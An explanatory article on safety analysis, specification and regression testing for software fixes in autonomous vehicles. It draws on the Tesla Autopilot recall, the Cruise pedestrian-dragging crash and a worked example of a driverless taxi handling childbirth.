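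Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for about 2.03 million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. Tesla said the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. The software remedy included more prominent visual alerts, extra checks and eventual suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to the recall report quoted by Teslarati.

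NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives these reasons:

- The agency knew of 20 crashes after the remedy.
- Its preliminary tests of cars with the remedy raised concerns.
- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall.

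The tests are better evidence of whether the remedy worked than the twenty crashes, because there might have been more crashes without it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the camera was obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. The remedy may still have helped when the camera had a clear view, which this result does not cover.

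The usual measure of a recall's progress is less informative here because part of the fix is opt-in. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, as remedied by late January 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many owners had turned on the optional part or left it on. In an impact analysis before release, developers could have identified this problem by asking what a driver who wanted to misuse Autopilot would do with the setting.

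As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query or published its conclusions. A recall query can reveal what a manufacturer's analysis missed, but drivers may rely on an inadequate remedy for years before it does.

### When a fix cannot wait

Change procedures can also cause harm by delaying urgent fixes. While engineers trace dependencies and wait for approval, the original fault remains in service. In simplified form, an extra check is worth the delay if:

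reduction in the chance of a bad fix × injuries a bad fix would cause > injuries per day from the original fault × days of delay

Suppose a fault injures one person every ten days and a full analysis takes five days. Delaying the fix until the analysis is done leads to 0.5 injuries on average. If the analysis reduces the chance of a bad fix from 20% to 5%, and a bad fix would injure two people before anyone corrected it, the analysis prevents 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 injuries on average. It is better here to release the fix and complete the analysis afterwards.

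The result changes if the company can restrict the system in the meantime. A restriction that prevents 90% of the injuries from the original fault reduces the expected injuries from the delay to 0.05, and the full analysis becomes worth the wait. Engineers rarely know these numbers precisely, but a restriction can easily affect the result more than any uncertainty about them.

Companies can also match the amount of scrutiny to the hazard, and the standards already allow for this. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and the amount of testing after a change depends on the level. IEC 62304 has three classes. The lowest is for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, and the highest is for software that could cause death or serious injury. In aviation, the US aerospace industry's trade association describes using relative risk to classify changes from minor to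 major (AIA, 2022).

NHTSA considered severity in another investigation of Tesla, over a feature for moving a parked car by phone. It closed the case in April 2026 after Tesla had released several software updates without a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The incidents were infrequent and mostly involved minor damage at low speed, with no reported injuries. NHTSA said that closing the case did not mean there was no safety defect.

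Engineers have to base their scrutiny of a change on what it can affect rather than on how much code it contains. The taxi's new line of code is short, but it can stop the car on the way to hospital or lock a patient inside. Engineers can trace the code in an afternoon and correct the seat-belt rule before release. If the hazard review will take another two weeks, the company could require support staff to check the cabin before any taxi leaves a hospital.

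## Specifying what happens before, during and after an event

A hazard review can show when a command could hurt someone, but engineers have to turn its findings into requirements that programmers can implement and testers can check. The requirement behind the labour patch covered one kind of emergency and specified one response. A requirement for the whole failure class has to start from the hazard and apply until somebody else takes charge of the patient.

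### From the incident to the hazard

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the guide to the hazard-review method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has engineers invert each hazard to get a constraint. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. A further constraint is that if aircraft do come too close, something must detect this and keep them from colliding.

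For the driverless taxi, this gives two constraints. The taxi must not continue an ordinary trip while someone inside needs urgent medical care. If it does, the operator must find out and get care to that person.

Neither constraint mentions labour or a hospital. The handbook advises against naming a solution this early, because engineers may then overlook a better one. Driving to the nearest hospital is one solution, but if a baby is born ten minutes away and an ambulance can meet the taxi in three, stopping to wait may be better.

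These constraints are too general to program, since no sensor measures whether someone needs urgent care. The engineers still have to work out which commands the taxi can give, when each one is dangerous, and what information the software needs to detect that danger.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA calls a command that can lead to a hazard in a particular context an unsafe control action, and distinguishes four kinds. For the command "drive to a hospital", they might look like this:

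| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A passenger has a heart attack, and the taxi continues to the booked address |
| Given when it causes a hazard | An ambulance crew is treating the mother at the kerb, and the taxi drives off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The taxi sets off before the passenger's companion has finished getting in |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The baby is born, labour ends, and the taxi turns back towards the booked address |

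The labour patch corrected one case of a missing command, but it also made the other three kinds of error possible. Now that the taxi can drive to a hospital on its own initiative, it can do so at the wrong time.

The context is the most useful part of each entry because it becomes the condition in the requirement. In full, the last entry is that the automated driving system stops driving to the hospital when a baby has been born but no medical crew has taken over. The engineers can turn this into a rule by forbidding it. They keep the entry on the list even if a safeguard, such as support staff who watch the cabin, should catch the mistake, because STPA requires them to assume the worst case. Safeguards can fail, as one did when the remote assistant in Austin wrongly answered "No" about a school bus.

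The analysts then ask why each unsafe action might occur, for example because of a faulty sensor or a missing requirement. This is the most open-ended part of the method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because new analysts may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

An aircraft accident that killed two people in September 1993 shows how guarding against one kind of unsafe action can lead to another. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, one side first, on a wet runway. To determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, the software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The uneven landing delayed the load on the struts, and the wheels were sliding on water instead of turning fast enough. The reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine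 seconds, by which time the aircraft had used more than half the runway.

According to Thomas (2018), the software worked as designed, and Airbus responded by lowering the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The lower threshold lets the software recognise a light touchdown sooner, so the command is less likely to come too late, but it also adds some risk that the command will come in flight. Airbus could not simply remove the threshold, because reverse thrust in flight can make an aircraft crash.

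### Tables of states and events

Once the engineers know the dangerous contexts, they can lay them out in a table. A state is a stage of the situation as the software represents it, such as "baby born". An event is something that can happen in that state, such as losing the phone connection. Each cell gives the response and, if necessary, the next state. The engineers then check two things:

- **Completeness:** Every combination of state and event has a response.
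- **Consistency:** No combination has two conflicting responses.

The Therac-25 at Tyler failed the first check, because it had no working response to an edit made while the magnets were moving.

In the late 1970s, engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began using tables to write requirements for the flight software of the A-7 attack aircraft. Their method became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996) describes how software can search SCR tables for errors, including missing cases and conflicts. The same year, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published automatic checks for completeness and consistency, which they tried on the requirements for TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft.

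Suppose the taxi's engineers draft two rules for the time after a birth. If the hospital is less than ten minutes away, keep driving. If an ambulance can arrive in less than ten minutes, pull over and wait for it. Each rule sounds sensible, but together they fail both checks:

| | Ambulance under 10 minutes away | Ambulance 10 minutes or more away |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital under 10 minutes away** | Both rules apply | Keep driving |
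| **Hospital 10 minutes or more away** | Pull over and wait | No rule applies |

Let H be the driving time to the hospital and A the time until an ambulance can reach the taxi. The engineers could replace the rules with:

- Keep driving if H ≤ A.
- Pull over and wait if H > A.

If H and A are both numbers, exactly one of H ≤ A and H > A is true, so the rules leave no case out and can't conflict. But if the taxi loses its connection to the ambulance service, A has no value and neither rule applies. The engineers need another rule for when A is unknown, such as having the taxi keep driving.

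Automatic checkers can also report problems that don't exist. A simple checker may treat "H ≤ A" and "H > A" as two unrelated statements and warn that both might be true at once. If a tool produces many such warnings, engineers have to sort through them by hand and may miss a real one.

### Keeping a requirement in force

A table shows what the taxi should do when an event occurs, but some duties have to last. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected common forms of requirement for software that proves properties of a system's design. Each form has a scope, the part of the system's operation during which the requirement applies. There are five:

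| Scope | When the requirement applies |
|---|---|
| Global | At all times |
| Before R | Until R first occurs |
| After Q | From Q onwards |
| Between Q and R | From Q to R, but only if R does occur |
| After Q until R | From Q to R, or indefinitely if R never occurs |

The last two look almost the same in ordinary English, but the difference matters in an emergency. In words, the requirement for the taxi is that from the birth until a medical crew takes over, it must either take the mother and baby to care or wait with them for care to arrive.

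To write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, let b mean that a baby has been born in the taxi, h that a medical crew has taken over both patients, and c that the taxi is taking them to care or waiting with them for it. With the scope "after b until h", the requirement is:

□((b ∧ ¬h) → (c W h))

The symbol □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The expression c W h means that c stays true until h becomes true, or indefinitely if h never does. So from the birth until the crew takes over, the taxi must always be either taking the mother and baby to care or waiting with them.

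With the scope "between b and h", it becomes:

□((b ∧ ¬h ∧ ◇h) → (c U h))

Here ◇h means that h becomes true at some point, and U works like W except that h must occur. If no crew ever takes over, ◇h is false, so the "if" part is never satisfied and the formula requires nothing. The mother and baby need the requirement most in this case, but a taxi that drove them back to the booked address, where nobody was waiting, would still comply with it.

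The original patch amounted to a simpler formula, □(l → d), which means that whenever a passenger is in labour (l), the taxi is driving to a hospital (d). Once the passenger is no longer in labour, the formula holds whatever the taxi does. The Waymo car that moved off when traffic hid the police officer had a similar problem if its software did not remember his signal.

The "after b until h" version leaves two gaps of its own. It doesn't require a crew to arrive, so the taxi could wait for hours and still comply. Dwyer and colleagues have a separate pattern, called response, for requiring one event to follow another. Its basic form sets no deadline, so the engineers would have to add one, such as requiring a call to 911 within ten seconds of the birth. The requirement also stops applying as soon as the crew takes over, when the mother may still have one foot in the car, so the taxi needs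 another rule for what happens after the handover.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between someone calling it there and its doors opening. Writing this requirement as a formula takes five nested "untils". The researchers also collected 555 real requirements from at least 35 sources, and 92% fitted one of their patterns. An engineer can usually pick a pattern and fill in the events, but still has to choose the right scope.

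### The childbirth table

The table below divides a birth in the taxi into four phases. In the first, the software has detected possible labour but nobody has spoken to the passenger. In the second, she or the support staff have confirmed it. In the third, the baby has been born. In the last, a medical crew has taken over care of both patients but is still working at the parked taxi. "Contact lost" means that the taxi can't reach support staff or emergency services. Cells marked "Patch" are cases the original patch handled.

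| Event | Labour suspected | Labour confirmed | Baby born | Care handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reached | Wait at the emergency entrance while staff speak to the passenger | **Patch:** stop and end the trip | Report two patients and wait for a crew | Should not happen: stop and ask the crew |
| Contact lost | Drive to hospital | **Patch:** keep driving to hospital | Drive to hospital and tell the passenger to phone 911 | Stay parked |
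| Heavy bleeding | Call 911 and follow the dispatcher's advice | Call 911 and follow the dispatcher's advice | Call 911 and follow the dispatcher's advice | Alert the crew and stay parked |
| Baby not breathing | The software missed the birth: move to "baby born" | The software missed the birth: move to "baby born" | Connect the passenger to 911 for instructions | Alert the crew and stay parked |
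| False alarm | Resume the trip once the passenger confirms | **Patch:** resume the trip when the detector no longer reports labour | Ignore it and continue to care | Stay parked until the crew releases the taxi |

The patch filled three of the 20 cells, all in one column, and two of those three need correcting. A taxi that ends the trip on reaching the hospital may leave before anyone has come out to help. The patch also assumes a false alarm whenever the detector stops reporting labour, but the detector also stops reporting labour when the baby is born. Resuming the trip is right after a false alarm but dangerous after a birth, so the software has to distinguish the two.

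A cell for an event that should not happen in a given state still needs an entry. If a passenger says that her baby isn't breathing while the software is still in "labour confirmed", the software is in the wrong state. It should correct the state, then act on the corrected one.

How urgently the taxi must act depends on medical facts that software engineers have to get from outside their field. The World Health Organization advises drying a newborn immediately and keeping it warm, preferably against the mother's skin. If the baby doesn't start breathing after drying and stimulation, someone should begin ventilating its lungs within a minute of birth. Severe bleeding can kill a healthy mother within hours. A hospital ten minutes away is too far for a baby who isn't breathing, so the taxi has to get instructions to someone in the cabin first.

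From the table and this guidance, the engineers can write the missing requirements:

1. Once the software suspects labour, the taxi must head for medical care, or wait for it, until a crew takes over or someone speaks to the passenger and confirms a false alarm.
2. When a baby is born, the taxi must tell 911 that there are two patients, warm the cabin and keep a voice line open.
3. If the mother is bleeding heavily or the baby is not breathing, the taxi must connect the passenger to a dispatcher at once. The dispatcher decides whether it should drive on or stop for an ambulance.
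4. If the taxi loses contact, it must drive to the nearest suitable hospital and tell the passenger to try 911 on her own phone.
5. On meeting a crew or reaching the hospital, the taxi must stay parked with its doors unlocked until the crew has both patients and says that it can leave.
6. After a birth, a false-alarm signal must not cancel any of these duties.

Each requirement depends on information the taxi may not have. The STPA handbook derives the feedback a controller needs from each of its responsibilities. For example, a brake controller that has to respond to skids needs wheel speeds to detect them. Cabin cameras may not show whether a newborn under a coat is breathing, but the mother can say so over the voice line. The voice line therefore works as a sensor in this design, and if contact is lost, the taxi also loses its best source of information about bleeding and breathing. Requirement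 4 has to be reasonably safe without that information.

Events can also coincide. Each of the five events may or may not be present, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations in each phase and 128 in all. A table of 128 cells would be tedious to fill in and hard to review. Setting an order of priority is easier. For instance, requirement 3 applies whenever the taxi can reach a dispatcher, and requirement 4 applies when it can't.

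The table so far covers only childbirth. Replacing "labour" with "urgent medical need" makes requirements 1, 4 and 5 work for the other emergencies in the failure class too, including when a passenger has collapsed for no obvious reason. The extra rules are for the newborn. If the engineers had started with the general requirements, the taxi would have responded reasonably to most emergencies before they wrote any rule specific to birth.

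### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

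The gap was in a response that Cruise had designed in advance and not, as far as is known, in an emergency patch. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's cars would often pull over out of traffic after a collision, and otherwise stay where they were. The software chose between these responses based on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

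In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. In the extract below, zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and the last column adds the response a fuller specification might have required.

| Seconds | What happened | Possible requirement |
|---:|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predictions put the Nissan and the pedestrian on possible collision paths, but it did not consider a crash between them | Slow down when a person in the next lane may be hit |
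| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her | Treat a person hit nearby as an immediate danger |
| −2.0 | The car stopped tracking her, apart from intermittent detections | Remember that a person is close by |
| 0 | The car hit her with its front bumper but recorded a side impact | Allow for an error in the impact's location |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop | Stay stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over | Wait until somebody has located her |
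| 5.8 | Wheel slip caused by her legs put the car into a restricted mode, which slowed it to a stop | Treat the resistance as a sign that someone may be trapped |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for the last time | Stay parked until rescuers release it |

The pedestrian was low to the ground and largely hidden from the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, just before the impact. The software wrongly recorded a side collision, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane and had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second, but an error in its map made the position look unacceptable.

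A table of collision types would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Suppose it had one row for frontal impacts with a person, with the response "stay", and one for side impacts, with the response "pull over". The table could be complete and consistent, and the software would still have followed the wrong row because it had the wrong information about the impact.

STPA's question about when a command causes a hazard is more useful here. Pulling over is dangerous when a person is underneath the car, and engineers can state that condition without mentioning a Nissan, a side impact or a map. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They may have been right that nobody would have predicted the exact sequence. But a person could also end up under a car after falling from a bicycle or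 slipping at the kerb, and the engineers could have asked what the car should do then without foreseeing this crash.

The requirement has the same form as the one for the newborn. Let k mean that the car has hit something that might be a person, e that someone has established that nobody is under or against the car, and m that the car is moving under its own power after stopping. Then:

□((k ∧ ¬e) → (¬m W e))

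After a collision that may have involved a person, the car may brake to a stop but must not move again until someone has established that it is safe. Koopman similarly recommends that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be known before any movement. The rule works only if the software detects that the car may have hit a person, which Cruise's software did that night because it treated unidentified objects as possible people. The software doesn't need to identify which side of the car was hit, so the rule would have applied despite the wrong classification.

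Waiting for a person to check would have delayed the car very little. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, while the car was still moving, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps. But a remote check alone might not have been enough. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor based on the remote staff's description, and the first videos the staff received did not show the dragging. After a suspected collision with a person, it would be safer to keep the car still until someone at the scene has looked underneath.

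This requirement is much easier to write after the accident than before. Nobody can show that Cruise's engineers would have found it if they had used STPA in 2022. The case shows that STPA leads engineers to ask a relevant question, and that their answer needn't include the unlikely events that led up to the accident.

### The recall remedy

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, two days after California suspended its permits, and filed the recall on 2 November. The recall covered 950 units of the driving software. Cruise updated the part that detected collisions and chose the response, and said that with the new version the car would have stayed still on 2 October. It installed the update on cars with human supervisors and promised to do the same for the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

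That statement describes the triggering failure. The report describes the defect somewhat more broadly, as one that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, but it doesn't say how the new software decides that nobody is trapped. The update could have applied a general rule against moving after hitting a person, or only improved the classification of impacts like this one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the official form, doesn't specify which, and gives the cause as "NR", for "not reported".

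Cruise's engineers spent about three weeks looking for other cases by reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable situations. They estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week, the distance Waymo's fleet covered in late 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks.

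Nobody learned how well the remedy worked in driverless service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation in January 2025, notes that Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA had opened the investigation to determine whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians before a collision. Cruise gave the agency 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and in each one the car had tried to avoid the person. The recall addressed only what the cars did after a collision, so it did not cover the behaviour in the first rows of the timeline.

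After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation to examine both the car's caution near the school and its response after the impact (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

### Missing states and dangerous stops

A table is complete only for the states and events its writers thought of. The childbirth table has no row for the pull-over button, although the passenger may press it to meet an ambulance. It also has no rows for twins, a second passenger who needs to get out, or a crash on the way to hospital. A checking tool would still report that all 20 cells have a response, because it can't detect missing rows. People who know the situation have to look for them, which for the taxi means asking midwives, ambulance crews and support staff as well as programmers.

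Engineers can add a last row, "anything else", with a general response such as stopping and calling for help, so that the taxi has something to do in an unexpected situation. But this row also makes the table formally complete even if the engineers gave the other rows little thought, so a reviewer should ask which situations they expect it to cover.

The general response also has to be safe wherever the software will use it. Cruise meant pulling over to be the cautious option. The industry calls such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly.

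Stopping immediately can also be dangerous. Cruise issued another recall in 2024 because its cars sometimes braked unexpectedly, which could cause a vehicle following closely to hit them, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. A taxi with a newborn inside might stop in a tunnel with no phone signal, and any car might stop on a railway crossing or beside a fire.

A rule to stay stopped needs exceptions, and each exception needs its own check. If a car has hit a pedestrian on a railway crossing and a train is coming, either staying still or driving off could kill her. To fill in a table for this case, engineers have to decide in advance who the car should call, what it should tell them and which movements it must not make on its own, although no table can make the choice safe. The choice is much easier on an ordinary city street, where making sure that nobody is under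 the car is worth blocking a lane for a few minutes.

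## Regression testing, staged release and rollback

The childbirth table gives the taxi's engineers 20 responses to test, and a patch that corrects one of them can break another. Before releasing a patch, they need to check that the original failure no longer happens, that the software handles related cases, and that everything that used to work still does. For the labour patch, they would replay the recordings of women in labour, which was the only test in the original example. They would also test how the software handles a birth on the way and a passenger with a heart attack, and check that the pull-over button still stops the car.

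### Choosing which old tests to run

The simplest way to look for regressions is to run every existing test again. This can take too long for a driving system with many thousands of simulated trips, so engineers often run only the tests that a change could affect. To choose them, they need a record of which code each test uses. A small version for the taxi might look like this:

| Test | Route choice | Rule for ending the trip | Door locks | Fare | Minutes |
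|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Ordinary trip | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 |
| Labour on the way to work | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 20 |
| Two passengers get out separately | | ✓ | ✓ | | 15 |
| Road closed ahead | ✓ | | | | 30 |
| Discounted fare | | | | ✓ | 5 |
| Door jams while parked | | | ✓ | | 10 |

Suppose the engineers change the rule for ending a trip so that the taxi waits at the hospital until an ambulance crew releases it. The first three tests use that rule and take 45 minutes, half as long as the full set.

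Rothermel and Harrold described a way to make this choice in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). A selection is "safe" if it leaves out no existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Record which branches of the old program each test takes.
2. Represent the old and new versions as graphs, with arrows showing which statement can run next.
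3. Follow both graphs from the start, and mark every arrow that leads to different code in the two versions.
4. Select every test that took a marked arrow.

Engineers can skip a test that never reaches the changed lines, because it will run the same statements in the new version and give the same result, provided nothing else affects that result. In a program with several concurrent tasks, like the Therac-25's, a change that slows one task can alter the order in which the others act, even in a test that never reaches the changed lines. A driving simulator may also give slightly different results each time it runs the same scene.

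Engineers can also run the tests in order of priority. If only the labour test would reveal a fault, running it first finds the fault after 20 minutes instead of 45. Engineers can't know in advance which test will reveal a fault, so they usually start with tests that failed recently, run much of the changed code or cover the worst hazards. Ordering the tests is less risky than running only some of them, because the engineers can still complete the whole set if they have time.

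None of this helps with a case nobody wrote a test for. The six tests above don't include paramedics who get into the taxi and out again, so the taxi can pass all of them and still drive off with the mother inside. Safe selection guarantees only that the shorter run finds every failure the full run would have found.

### Varying a recorded incident

Engineers can create new test cases by rebuilding an incident in a simulator and changing its details. If a car passed a school bus, for example, they might vary the distance at which the lights start flashing, the time of day, the type of bus, the car's lane, the traffic behind it and the position of the nearest child. Five values for each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

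Many faults depend on only one or two particular values, so engineers can start with a well-chosen set of 25 cases that includes every pair of values across the six details. This set would find a fault that appears with one type of bus at dusk, but it could miss one that also requires the car to be in a particular lane, because 25 cases can't include every combination of three values.

The simulation also has to include the part of the system that might fail. Engineers can save computing time by giving the driving software the information that a bus is ahead with its lights flashing. This would be enough to test the priority rule that Waymo changed in its hotfix, but it would skip the step in which the software recognises the lights. The car could stop in all 15,625 simulations and still drive past a real bus whose lights it had misread. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS similarly left out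 the cockpit warnings.

Simply replaying recorded traffic also doesn't show how other vehicles would respond to the patched car. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind it still follows its recorded path and may drive through it in the simulation. The other vehicles therefore need to react, but then the results depend on how realistically the simulator models their drivers.

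### Checking a rule on generated cases

In property-based testing, engineers write a general rule, and a program generates many inputs to try to break it. QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000, popularized the method. For the taxi, the rule could be that it must not start its next booking while anyone is still inside. The program would then generate random sequences of people getting in and out.

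It might find the failure from the hazard review, in which the software counts two paramedics when they get out after a birth but does not count them when they get in.

Most such tools then look for a shorter sequence that still breaks the rule. Here they could remove the birth and one of the paramedics. In the shorter sequence, the count starts at one and falls to zero after a second person gets in and out. The taxi could therefore leave with its passenger still on board after a friend gets in to help with a suitcase and gets out again. The shorter example shows that the fault is unrelated to childbirth and predates the patch.

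The test generator has to be able to produce the dangerous case. If its developers assume that people get in only at the start of a trip, it can run a million sequences without finding this fault. The formulas from the specification can serve as the test's rules, including the one that requires the taxi to stay with the mother and baby until a crew takes over, but an error in a formula then becomes an error in the test.

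### Comparing related inputs

Engineers can often say how a car's behaviour should change when the scene changes, even if they cannot specify the exact right output, such as how fast it should approach a particular junction. Metamorphic testing checks these relationships between outputs. For example, if a car is waiting for a school bus with flashing lights, adding another car behind it should not make it drive on. This test could have caught the conflict that Waymo described, because it puts the car in another vehicle's way without changing its duty to stay stopped.

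Zhou and Sun used the method on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). They added random points to lidar scans outside the area in which the software looked for obstacles, so the points shouldn't have affected what it detected there. But the software detected fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 tests with 10 extra points, and in 335 of 1,000 with 1,000 extra points. These figures show what the method can find, but Apollo has changed since then, so they don't measure how well the current software works.

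A metamorphic test can also miss an error that affects both outputs. A car that ignores every school bus behaves the same with or without another car behind it, so it passes the test. Engineers still need some tests for which they know the correct output.

They should also withhold some of the generated cases from whoever writes the patch. A patch revised to pass known tests may fail others, as in the experiment that Wu and colleagues reviewed.

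### Retraining can change distant behaviour

If the taxi misses a school bus because a neural network failed to recognise the bus's lights, engineers may train the network on more pictures of buses. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which the network also uses for other pictures, so improving one case can affect another that looks unrelated.

A very small model shows how. Suppose it scores an object by adding two measurements, the brightness of its red lights and the strength of their flashing. It multiplies each by a weight of 1 and reports a school bus if the total is at least 1.5. In low sun, a real bus scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the model misses it. Training on this example raises the weights to 1.12 and 1.16:

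| Object | Red | Flashing | Old score | New score | Correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| School bus in low sun | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.60 | Bus |
| Tow truck with warning lights | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.59 | Not a bus |

The model now recognises the bus but also mistakes the tow truck for one, so the car might stop for no reason in fast traffic. A real network can have millions of weights, and nobody can work out all these effects by reading the weights. Including old examples in the new training data makes such changes less likely but can't rule them out.

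Engineers therefore run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare them case by case. The result for 10,000 invented scenes might be:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version right** | 9,620 | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | 180 | 120 |

An update to a car's object-detection software might raise accuracy from 97% to 98% but get 80 scenes wrong that the old version handled correctly, errors sometimes called negative flips. The new version may be ready for release if most of these errors are harmless, such as labelling a parked van as a lorry, but not if 30 of them are failures to detect a child, even though average accuracy has improved.

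Wang and colleagues applied the same idea when they compared AI-written patches with developers' fixes. For a car, the comparison should include its final decisions as well as the output of the retrained part. Comparing what the cars did beside stopped buses would have been more likely to reveal the problem with Waymo's August 2025 release than comparing predictions alone.

A company can make this comparison on real roads by running the new software in the background while the old version drives. This exposes the new software to situations that engineers didn't think to simulate. But the test shows only its first decision in each situation. If the new version would have stopped and the old version drives on, the company can't observe what would have happened after the stop.

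### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the patched cars meet n stopped school buses and stop correctly every time. If the true chance of a failure at each bus is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives:

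p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For school buses, it works out as follows:

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures possible in 10,000 encounters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Waymo said its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, so a failure rate of 0.1% could still mean several violations every week. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a patch works if the original failure was rare. If the unpatched software failed once in 1,000 encounters, it would get through 300 without a failure about 74% of the time, but through 3,000 only about 5% of the time.

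The encounters also have to be independent and similar to those on the road. Testing 3,000 variations of one recorded incident, or passing the same bus 3,000 times on a sunny afternoon, provides less evidence than meeting 3,000 buses in ordinary traffic. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new version unless engineers can show that the change does not affect how the car responds to buses.

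A clean result may also apply to only one cause of the hazard. Suppose 100 violations have three causes:

| Cause | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong priority | 60 | 0 |
| Missed signals | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong answer from a remote assistant | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** |

In this example, the patch completely removes the largest cause of violations, but 40% of the violations remain. The numbers are invented because nobody has published the share of violations due to each cause for Waymo. Tests of the priority rule alone will all pass because they don't involve the other causes. Even tests in ordinary traffic could miss the remaining failures. If the overall failure rate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 0.4 in 1,000, there is still about a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 encounters.

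### Releasing in stages

Because tests before release leave so much uncertainty, companies often install new software on a few vehicles first and add more if it works well. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 car-days, meaning one car driving for 1,000 days or 1,000 cars driving for one. A fleet of 3,000 cars could receive it in three stages of a week each:

| Stage | Cars | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
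|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First week | 30 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Second week | 300 | 2.1 | 88% |
| Third week | 3,000 | 21 | Almost 100% |

The company will probably miss the fault in the first week but has a good chance of catching it in the second, after about two failures instead of 21. A much rarer fault could pass through every stage. Cars that still have the old software are a useful comparison if they drive in the same places at the same times. Otherwise, school bus violations might drop only because the school holidays have started.

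The company has to monitor for the hazard, not only for the failure it corrected. After a school bus patch, it should review every case in which a vehicle passes a stopped bus, including those that follow a remote assistant's answer, as well as unnecessary stops in traffic. It should decide beforehand what result will stop the release, because people who have worked on a patch for weeks may otherwise explain away the first bad sign.

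A staged release delays an urgent correction for most of the fleet. If the old software is dangerous, the company can restrict the cars that don't yet have the new version, for example by keeping them away from school routes at certain times.

### Going back to the earlier version

If new software causes problems, a company can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. This is often quicker than writing another patch, and people already have experience with the old version. But the company has to keep a working copy, and the old version has to work with the current hardware, maps and data. For example, if the new version stores trips in a different format, the old one may not be able to read them.

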